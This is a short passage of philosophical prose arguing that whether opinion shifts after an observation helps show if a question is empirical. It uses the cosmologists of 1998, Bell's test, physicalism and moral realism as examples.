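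It is more informative if people change their minds after an observation and can say why the observation matters. Cosmologists did this in 1998, which is good evidence that they had been asking an empirical question. The reason matters because opinion also changes with fashion, and mathematicians change their minds when someone publishes a proof. A question can also be empirical even if opinion on it isn't changing. Someone who polled physicists about Einstein's view in 1950 might have found them as stuck as philosophers are now, because Bell hadn't yet thought of his test.

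Support for physicalism hardly changed between 2009 and 2020, but experiments in those years mostly compared theories that physicalists and dualists can both accept. If physiologists found nerve cells that fired without any physical cause, many physicalists would probably change their minds. It is much harder to think of an observation that would change the minds of non-naturalist moral realists.
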